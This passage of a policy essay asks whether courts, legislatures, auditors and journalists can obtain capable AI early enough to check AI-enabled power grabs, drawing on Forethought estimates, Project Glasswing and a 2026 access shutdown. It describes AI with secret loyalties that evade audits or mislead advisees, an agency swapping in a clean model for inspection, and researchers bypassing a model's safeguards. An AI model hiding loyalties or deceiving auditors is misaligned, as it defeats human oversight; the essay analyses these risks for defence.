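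Advanced AI could also make a completed coup harder to reverse. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana after which the military handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied, and the country could not function well without them. A regime that could replace these people with AI would have less reason to give way, so there may be less time to reverse a coup than past cases suggest.

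### If AI speeds up AI research

So far, a four-month lag has left open models four months of ordinary progress behind. The same lag would leave them much further behind if AI took over AI research and progress accelerated.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI progress could speed up once a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They think there is about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will then take place within one year. They put the chance of the same progress within four months at about 40%, and of ten years' progress within one year at about 20%.

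Their model holds the amount of computing power constant and considers only improvements in software. They assume that software has recently been doubling in effectiveness every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. Automating research speeds this up at once by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, which would shorten the doubling time to about 11 days. After that,

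next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress, and r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With the median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling is initially about 3% quicker. The model also lowers r as software improves, so progress eventually slows and stops at a limit.

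They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. If software progress alone became eight times as fast, overall progress would therefore be four times as fast. If that pace held, the first year would bring four years of progress.

A lag that stays the same on the calendar can then correspond to a much larger gap in capability. Assuming that progress is even within each period, the gaps are:

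| Pace of the leader's progress | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4 months of progress | 7 months of progress |
| Three years' progress in one year | 1 year | 1 year 9 months |
| Three years' progress in four months | 3 years | At least 3 years |

Forethought's report on coups compares three years of progress to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. An auditor with the best open model might still be that far behind the company it was auditing.

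The calendar lag would probably not stay the same, either. Suppose the leader speeds up to m times the old pace while open developers continue as before. A capability that the leader reaches t months into the acceleration then appears in open models after a lag of

L + (m − 1)t.

With L = 4 and m = 3, a capability from month 6 takes 16 months to reach open models. For the lag to stay at four months, an open developer would have to automate its own research four months after the leader, speed up just as much and keep publishing its weights. That is a lot to expect of companies with far fewer chips. Ideas might also leak more slowly. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that employees who move between AI companies help stop any one company getting very far ahead, and Davidson agreed that this evens things out somewhat. If AI does the research, fewer people will have ideas to take with them.

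There are good reasons to doubt these estimates, and Forethought itself puts little faith in the specific numbers. The value of r is especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start at 1.4, based on data on how efficiently researchers trained computer-vision models. They raise it to 2.8 and then 4 to allow for improvements that those data miss, then cut it to 3, 1.7 and finally 1.2 for other reasons. Each adjustment involves judgement, and the result is only just above 1, the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress.

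Chips might also limit progress more than the model assumes. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company with 30 times as many researchers would still have the same number of chips. The model assumes more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. One source for its initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace. The main scenario also has no pauses for people to check safety or legal risk.

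Forethought acknowledges that Erdil and Barnett doubt such an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which Forethought equates to about one year of recent progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a leader could gain roughly an extra year on everyone else, but not a lead as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Progress could also be faster than the model suggests, because computing power would probably keep growing, which the model leaves out. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, because earlier systems may already have found the easiest improvements. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, although this version used more optimistic values for r and for how far software could improve.

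The estimates date from August 2025 and apply only if AI fully automates AI research. Still, even a 30% chance, half the estimated 60%, would be high enough to matter for a safeguard intended for emergencies. Waiting for open models works worst in the cases most dangerous to checking institutions, because the acceleration that would make those models arrive too late would also give a small group its exclusive advantage.

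### Does the defence need equally good AI?

The best reply for open models is that defenders may not need to match the leader. They may only need AI that is good enough for their task, and for many tasks open models may already be good enough. Similarly, Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that if defence is easier than attack, a country might get most of the benefit from a fairly small amount of computing power and defend itself without matching the United States.

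If this is right, the catch-up lag no longer matters for those tasks. Suppose an audit office wants to compare thousands of procurement contracts and find payments that don't match. That job doesn't get harder when someone trains a better model elsewhere. By November 2026, the best open model had matched a closed model from about two months earlier on Raschka's index. If a model of that standard can do the job, the office can start preparing today, and the only remaining delay is its own setup time.

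Other tasks get harder as the leader's AI improves. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in an AI is competing with whoever hid it. Davidson argued on AXRP that a company could teach its AI to pass the company's own tests, and that the AI might then also pass outside auditors' tests, which would be unfamiliar but much less sophisticated. Defending a network against a model that finds new vulnerabilities is a similar contest. For checks like these, Davidson preferred two or three frontier developers whose systems could examine one another's. He told 80,000 Hours that this did not require publishing the weights of superhuman AI.

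Most tasks probably fall somewhere in between, and a defender can manage with a model that is somewhat out of date. Let d be the largest gap a task allows, in months of progress at the recent pace. An open model is adequate if

m × L ≤ d,

where m is again how many times faster than the recent pace the leader is progressing. Suppose a task allows a gap of 12 months. At the recent pace, open models are adequate with either lag. If progress is three times as fast, a 4-month lag is only just short enough and a 7-month lag is too long. If it is nine times as fast, both are much too long. AI that is good enough for a contest today could therefore stop being good enough within months, even if open developers kept to their usual schedule.

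People who have debated whether open models would arrive too late disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t …* criticises *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI taking over AI research, for leaving out open models, which the essay assumed were about a year behind. One of the forecasters replied that a year's delay would make open models irrelevant once AI was rapidly improving itself. When asked for supporting research, the forecaster said the answer depended on how fast AI improved and cited only the forecast's own research.

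The essay was mainly about terrorists and hostile states, but its argument also applies to defenders. If a year-old model is capable enough to be dangerous in a terrorist's hands, it can probably do serious work for a parliament. The forecaster expected the leader's many superintelligent systems to detect and stop most such terrorists. If so, someone who had seized those systems could presumably watch and outmanoeuvre the parliament too. The two cases differ somewhat, because a terrorist needs to succeed only once, while a parliament has to keep resisting.

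Adequate AI could also help by delaying a power grab. Suppose consolidation would take eight months and open models lag by seven, so a prepared court would have the matching open model for only one month. If an older model helps the court delay an unlawful decree by three months, the court would have the matching model for four months. That is a substantial gain at the recent pace of progress. But if the leader is making three years of progress every four months, the delay also gives the leader more than two years' worth of further improvement.

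## What checking institutions would do with capable AI

A court or newspaper benefits from a capable model only if it has something to use the model on and the authority to act on the results. Its other needs, and whether its AI has to match the leader's, depend on the job.

### Checking AI for hidden loyalties

An independent firm, a government AI institute or a rival AI company could audit a model for secret loyalties, ideally before an army or a ministry starts using it. An auditor who can only query the model will probably miss them. The AI policy publication Policy Gradients describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had the weights and training data found it, but a team that had only query access, as most outside auditors do, did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026) likewise found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits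 limited to querying mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checking the training data worked better.

Forethought therefore wants companies to give auditors the weights and training data, and ideally the training code and the history of changes to it. A company has little reason to hand these over, so the auditor probably needs a law or a procurement contract that requires it. If the company still refuses, the fallback is to have an internal team audit with full access while outsiders audit with less. This is weak protection against a chief executive, because the internal team works for the chief executive.

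Auditors also need AI research capabilities close to those of the company they audit. Once AI does most AI research, a company could otherwise put far more work into hiding a loyalty in its models than auditors could put into finding it. Forethought argues that no small group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power.

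However, the auditor may not need equally capable AI on the day of the audit. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that every AI company could send a copy of its weights to a secure store, where people could test them years later with better tools. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, would show whether the stored copy matches the model the company is running. An open model that arrives a year late could then still help expose a secret loyalty, provided nobody has already used it to seize power.

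### Securing an institution's own systems

A parliament or newspaper can use AI to look for flaws in its own network without anyone's permission, but it needs engineers who can fix what the AI finds, and either access to the software's code or cooperation from its suppliers.

Forethought gives higher priority to the systems of AI developers, the military and the bodies that oversee the developers, because someone could stage a coup by hacking autonomous weapons. If one company's AI designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might share flaws, and an attacker could seize many at once.

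Defenders need AI nearly as good as the attacker's, because the attacker only has to find one flaw the defenders missed. If the defenders' model finds 95 flaws out of 100 and the attacker's model finds all of them, the attacker still has five to use. One of the better arguments for early access is that a head start partly makes up for a weaker model, since defenders can fix flaws before the attacker has a model good enough to find them.

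Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it. Forethought suggests having several people oversee the work, so that nobody is the only one who knows about an important vulnerability. It would also exclude AI companies' executives and the staff who do the final training, because they are well placed to insert secret loyalties.

### Following records and money

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive orders a robot workforce to build an army of tiny drones. The factories would have no human workers to blow the whistle, but they would still need land, electricity and parts. A journalist, tax authority or audit office could use AI to compare customs data, land registers and company accounts, and might notice that a factory is buying far more motors than its declared products require.

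An audit office may be able to demand a ministry's accounts, while a newspaper has to rely on public records and leaks. If the records are genuine, today's open models should be enough to analyze them. But if the leader's AI can forge a consistent set of invoices, payments and emails, investigators will need either much better AI or records from someone the leader doesn't control, such as a foreign bank.

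### Strategic and legal advice

A leader attempting an executive coup could use AI for political advice. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would also let a government enforce laws against its opponents where it previously lacked the staff to do so.

Opposition parties, legislatures and courts could use similar AI to prepare. A legislator might ask which emergency powers would let a president postpone an election, and then get the law changed while there are still enough votes. The relevant law is mostly public, but acting on the advice takes formal powers, such as a vote in the legislature or the right to bring a case.

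It is unclear how good the AI must be for this. Forethought thinks extra workers help less in political strategy than in technology research, which makes it harder to predict what superhuman strategic skill would achieve. On AXRP in 2025, Davidson recalled two studies that found AI close to the most persuasive humans. But he expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically during training. Competent AI is probably enough to find a gap in a law. Campaigning against a leader who has much better AI is a more direct contest, so having equally good AI would matter more.

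The AI adviser might also be disloyal. Forethought warns that secretly loyal AI could give a leader's opponents misleading advice. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is much less serious than a plot, but an opposition party would be wise to compare advice from several developers' models.

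### Deterring an attempt

Checking institutions may not have to defeat a power grab if they can make it look unlikely to succeed. Let W be the value of winning to the plotter, K the cost of failing and p the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile for the plotter if pW is greater than (1 − p)K, which means

p > K / (W + K).

A plotter who would lose as much by failing as they would gain by winning needs a better than 50% chance of success to justify trying. Checking institutions that cut the chance from 60% to 45% would then prevent the attempt. But if the plotter would gain nine times as much by winning as they would lose by failing, any chance above 10% is enough, and the same cut wouldn't change their decision. A leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office has little to lose by trying.

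Forethought is hopeful about deterrence because many potential plotters might act only if they happened to get a clear opportunity.

Since soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, plotters also gain a lot by deceiving them. In another Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Fewer officers would believe this if they had a second adviser from another developer, or if a trusted newspaper could quickly find out which units had refused to join. The newspaper would need contacts in the barracks and a way to publish that the plotters couldn't block, but its AI would only have to be adequate. These preparations would deter the plotters only if they knew about them in advance.

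### Who should get which capability

Forethought proposes different recipients for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who should have it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The public in most cases; otherwise company employees and boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Wide use is mostly beneficial and prevents one actor from gaining an overwhelming advantage |
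| Cyber | At first only people securing critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military; others later | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them |
| AI research | Employees and auditors | Others can detect sophisticated secret loyalties |
| Military | No wide sharing; several government bodies oversee development and use | The capability is dangerous in itself |

The strategy category includes the work of civil servants, lawyers, campaign managers and lobbyists, as well as forecasting and persuasion. Forethought thinks sharing these skills widely is unlikely to be catastrophic, except possibly for AI so persuasive that giving it to everyone would destabilise society. It wants both the legislature and the executive to supervise military research, with similar oversight for any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons.

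The scheme is encouraging for early access because the skills a parliament or court needs most are among the safest to share. But one general-purpose model may have all four kinds of capability, so publishing its weights to share its legal skills would also release its hacking skills.

Forethought also compares coup risk with proliferation risk, the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries get a dangerous capability. If nobody has access, both risks are low as long as the safeguards hold, but anyone who gets around them will be the only person with the capability. Forethought strongly advises against giving access to a single actor, because nobody else could then keep that actor in check. Sharing access among several trusted actors lowers the coup risk while keeping the capability from the public. Giving everyone access does the most to prevent exclusive access, but it also gives terrorists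 the capability. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes the same tension between coup risk and proliferation risk.

Some invented numbers show why giving the capability to a few recipients might be a good compromise. Suppose each recipient has a 50% chance of falling under the plotters' control and a 2% chance of leaking the capability, independently of the others.

| Number of recipients | Chance that plotters control all of them | Chance of at least one leak |
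|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 64% |

Giving access to five recipients instead of one removes most of the risk that the plotters control everyone with access. Expanding from five to fifty reduces that risk only a little further and makes a leak much more likely.

Where developers don't make strategic capabilities public, Forethought proposes giving trusted actors the same level of access as the head of state and the AI company's executives. These actors could include the company's board and many of its employees, auditors, regulators, both branches of government, members of several parties, trusted foreign governments, journalists and academics. This standard is demanding because if the chief executive uses an unreleased model with no restrictions, the legislature would get the same unrestricted model, and would get each new one at the same time. Trusted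 actors who don't get a capability should at least be able to monitor how others use it through logs and transcripts.

### A committee investigates an agency

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, Institute for Law and AI, 2026) describes a government AI that combines camera footage, intelligence, purchased data and mortgage applications to identify possible crimes. It also obtains warrants and decides which cases to recommend for prosecution. A malicious government could use it to pursue opponents and ignore allies. A legislative committee might suspect that an agency's system of this kind serves one official.

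The committee would probably start by demanding the system's written instructions. If the instructions are to put the official's orders first, the loyalty is open and the committee can find it without AI, as long as it has the power to get the documents. Forethought mentions subpoenas, regulation and conditions on funding as ways for the US Congress to insist on oversight of AI projects.

If the instructions look proper, the committee can use its own AI to compare cases. Suppose it finds 1,000 critics and 1,000 supporters of the official with similar evidence against them for the same offence. The agency's system recommended prosecuting 300 of the critics and 60 of the supporters, five times the rate for critics. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it isn't proof, because agency staff might, for example, have removed supporters' files before the system processed the rest. An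 existing open model could probably make the comparison.

The committee could then give the system invented case files that are identical except for the suspect's connection to the official, and repeat the test with other officials' names. If only this official's allies get lenient treatment, the system probably favours that person rather than powerful people in general. If it treats everyone alike, it may be fair, or it may have detected the test. To find out, the committee would need the weights, training data and usage logs, and probably AI nearly as capable as the builder's. It would also have to check that the fingerprint of the submitted weights matches that of the model in use, in case the agency had submitted a clean model while running a different one.

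If the committee finds a loyalty, it can publish the evidence, try to cut the agency's funding or ask a court to stop the system. But the agency might refuse to hand over anything, or the official's party might control the committee, and a better model wouldn't solve either problem.

### Force, information and computing power

Having a capable model wouldn't let a court physically stop an army of loyal robots, so any physical check has to be built into the robots before a crisis. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. Forethought also proposes dividing command of autonomous weapons among many officers, or requiring several people to approve orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. The protection comes from these arrangements, though checking institutions could use capable AI to test them.

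Checking institutions also need inside information from AI companies. Without it, a parliament with an excellent model may have no evidence to give the model. Forethought wants AI companies to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Where full publication would be dangerous, the information should still go to many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts.

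Unequal computing power is harder to fix. Forethought estimated that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. Suppose a thorough audit of an AI system takes 100,000 hours of AI work. A company running 100,000 copies could finish it in an hour. A committee running 100 copies of the same model would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and by then the company might have replaced the system.

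Forethought says rules against misuse are especially important when a few people hold most of the computing power needed for the best results. A shortage of computing power probably matters less for legal advice, where running extra copies of an AI may add little, than for audits and cyber defence.

Auditors sometimes need to check only a sample. If the committee did a random 1% of the work, its 100 copies would finish in ten hours. That could reveal widespread bias, but it could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

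### When plotters control the institution

Giving AI to checking institutions can backfire if the plotters already control some of them. A court full of loyalists could use it to write convincing justifications for illegal decrees, and a legislature could use it to plan the persecution of the opposition.

Forethought mainly proposes spreading access across parties and branches of government, and including people outside government. The benefit of adding institutions depends heavily on the independence assumed in the table above. If there is a 20% chance that a president will gain control of every state institution at once, adding more state institutions can't reduce the risk of total control below 20%. Adding newspapers and foreign governments can, although they have much less authority to stop the president.

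Rules on government AI offer some protection even when the people in charge are disloyal. Forethought recommends that such AI follow the law and serve its institution's official purpose, rather than a party or an individual. But the law is often unclear, and a leader may find loopholes that no one anticipated. If the AI were trained to defer completely to a court on what the law means, the judges could use it to stage a coup themselves. Forethought thinks the AI would do better to predict how the judges would rule in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define.

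### Requiring approval from Congress

O'Keefe would give Congress a say over particular AI systems before the executive branch uses them, much as the Senate has the power to confirm senior officials. If a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of a government department, their design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. Congress can't write rules in advance for every design choice, but it can judge a specific proposal.

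Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would ban AI in these areas by default, except for development and testing and for lower-risk systems, such as narrow AI. To use any other AI in these areas, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal. It would cover the system's design, safeguards and test results, its permitted users and uses, how others would oversee it, and which later changes would be allowed.

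After negotiations, Congress would approve the system by ordinary law. The law could set an expiry date, require regular reports and void the approval if the agency broke the conditions. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

In the committee's investigation, this would put the burden on the agency. The committee would receive documents about the system before it was used, instead of trying to force them out afterward. The agency couldn't lawfully start using the system until Congress was satisfied, so stalling would hurt the agency rather than the committee.

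O'Keefe also proposes a congressional AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared staff. They would examine proposed systems and run some tests of their own, using secure computers for classified ones. Even if the president's party controlled Congress, the minority's experts could expose a problem, though the minority might lack the votes to block the system. Such an office would be an obvious place to put capable AI because it would already have the information, expertise and legal role that a model can't provide.

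The main objection is that Congress is too gridlocked and polarised to judge complex technology, and might hold up useful government AI. O'Keefe accepts that these concerns are reasonable, but expects that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. The proposal also covers only the executive branch, so it wouldn't stop the head of an AI company from seizing power with the company's own systems. Congress could enact it only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which will be harder to get once a president depends on government AI.

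## Reserving access for chosen institutions

A court or parliament depends on whoever holds a frontier model's weights if it wants to use the model before the public can. The developer could offer it an ordinary account, a legal guarantee of access or its own copy of the weights. A copy gives the institution the most independence but would also be the most damaging if stolen.

### Accounts, guarantees and copies

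If an institution relies on an ordinary hosted account, the developer can refuse it as a customer, read and filter its requests, and close the account. A cloud company that hosts the model may be able to do the same, and a government can order either company to take any of these steps.

The filters can be very broad. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added smaller AI systems that check requests for signs of hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless and send them to an older model. Filters like these have already blocked defenders at Hugging Face, a platform for open models, and parliamentary engineers testing their own network could easily trigger them too.

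Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A committee that used Fable to investigate Anthropic would give the company a record of the committee's questions.

Anyone who steals an institution's password can use the model, and perhaps read the institution's work, until someone closes the account, but the weights stay with the developer.

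A contractual or statutory guarantee adds legal rights to the same technical arrangement. The developer could still filter, read or cut off the institution's use, but the institution could sue if this violated the guarantee. A contract would probably not help if the government ordered the developer to end the institution's access. A statute could bind the government as well, as long as the government obeys the law. If the guarantee covered a version with fewer filters, a stolen password would do more harm than one for an ordinary account, because the thief would get that version too.

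A developer can refuse to give an institution the model's weights or to replace them later with a newer version. But once the institution has the weights on its own secured hardware, the developer can't remotely filter, watch or stop what it does with them. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, and any secret loyalty it has would remain. A government could also send police to the building or cut off its electricity.

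Someone who steals a model's weights can keep them for good and train away the safeguards, just as they could if the developer had published the model. The thief's advantage shrinks as open models catch up. If open models trail the developer's by seven months, a thief who takes the weights two months after the developer first has them is about five months ahead of what everyone else can download. If the model is very good at hacking, that could be long enough to do serious harm.

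Each new recipient gives thieves another target. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the security of restricted models depends on every partner organisation as well as on the developer. They are writing about hosted access, but the warning applies even more to a court that stores the weights itself.

Institutions could reduce the risk by sharing control. For example, five institutions could each hold part of the key to an encrypted copy of the model's weights, with any three parts enough to unlock it. Plotters would need to control three institutions to unlock the copy or to stop the others from using it. If each institution independently had a 20% chance of falling under their control, they would have about a 6% chance of controlling at least three. However, the weights normally have to be decrypted to run, so the institutions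 would also have to guard the computers that run them.

### Project Glasswing

The closest working example of reserved access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

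The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, including Apple, Cisco, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, also took part. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants had only hosted access to the model, so Anthropic kept the weights.

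Anthropic published early results on 22 May in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

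Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers. By 22 May, the maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more fixes soon. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

The backlog was still there in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had entered 2,736 in its public ledger and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Claude also seemed to overstate the severity of the findings. Of those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3%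 those ratings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without releasing the details.

An audit office with a frontier model might find thousands of suspicious payments but have enough staff to investigate only fifty. Anthropic reported that business customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were faster than open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. In that case, the authority and staff to act seem to have mattered more than having the best model.

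### Who was left out

None of the launch partners was a legislature, court, newspaper, audit office or political party. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of these organisations' codebases could be catastrophic, and for most of the organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A constitutional court might not meet that standard, although hacking it at the right moment could help decide who governs the country.

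Access was unequal even within the US government. According to CyberScoop, the National Security Agency (NSA) had Mythos, but CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, reportedly did not. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt thought that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure were less involved in such programmes than technology companies were.

Glasswing is still a useful precedent for prepositioning. It showed that a developer could give dozens of organisations a dangerous model before the public had anything like it, and then expand the group within two months. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The partners had a head start of nearly seven months over people relying on open models, judging by Raschka's index. Their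 head start over users of other closed models was much shorter, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cyber benchmarks within weeks.

The restrictions may not have kept everyone else out. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

The main objection is that one company chose the recipients. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Including them is defensible because flaws in their software would affect billions of people. But a company has little reason to give its best model to an auditor or journalist who is investigating it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but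 warns that less well-meaning companies could use the precedent to control who benefits from AI.

The government also influenced the choice. In April, the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It went ahead with the larger expansion in June, after working with partners and the government for several weeks. At the launch, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. An independent body would be better for checking institutions, which may need to investigate both the company and the government.

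### Differential access

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a more systematic way to choose recipients. Its approach, called differential access, would give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through vetting and tiers, and by default restrict the most dangerous to a few defenders. They would still look for ways to help the other defenders.

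IAPS would choose defenders by how much damage an attack on them would do and how securely they could use the model. Glasswing began close to the most restrictive of these approaches. It had moved towards managed access by October 2026, when Anthropic created three tiers that security teams could apply to join.

These criteria work well for software companies but badly for many checking institutions. A small newspaper or provincial court may have weak security and few engineers, so it would come near the end of the queue however important it was to democracy. IAPS also describes a service in which a trusted operator keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences. A court could benefit from this without protecting an account or the weights. But the operator would learn how to break into the court's systems, so the job should not go to an executive that might want to break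 in.

In their later memo for IAPS, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the federal government should negotiate access to current and future models. They are right that many defenders need practical help to use a model, and the government knows about threats that companies can't see. But the White House offices they would put in charge would negotiate for agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, so a legislature or court would need another negotiator.

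### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026, a government order cut off customers' access to a frontier model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

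The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that several weaker models could do the same. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

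On 18 June, House members from both parties demanded an explanation (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, which had been using Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026).

On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from its controls. This restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

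Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to the title of the article quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

The Commerce Department's legal authority over remote access to AI models was in serious doubt. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already. These doubts didn't help customers in June, because Anthropic complied immediately. A court might not have helped them either: Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government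 would lose, since courts give it considerable leeway on national security.

For a checking institution, the speed is the most worrying part. One department acted through a private letter. A senior official later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). If a coup is over within a week, losing access for 19 days is as bad as losing it permanently.

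The June directive is good evidence that an executive can quickly interrupt access to a particular model, but weak evidence that it could deprive its opponents of all capable AI. The directive applied to foreign nationals and did not order a general shutdown, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and models from other companies. There was also no power grab in June, and the government may have had a real security concern.

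Some people suspected a political motive for the June directive because the Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department did this after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the directive. An institution that loses access in a crisis may also be unable to find out why.

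Much of the disruption occurred because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. A parliament whose staff had proved their citizenship in advance might have kept access under the same directive, if Anthropic could have separated them from other users. Verifying staff in advance would not protect their access against a broader order, but it would take little effort to arrange.

Switching to another American developer might not have provided a newer model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were.

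### The executive order

President Trump signed an order on early access to frontier models on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model's cyber capabilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30-day limit covers only the period before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

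The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also doesn't create any right that someone could enforce against the government in court, so a hospital that officials leave off the list of trusted partners can't use the order to demand a place.

The order is meant to spread access beyond national security agencies. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help other agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it defines "agencies" as executive departments and agencies, and it doesn't name Congress or the federal courts as recipients.

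The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank describes a hypothetical case where the government secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee.

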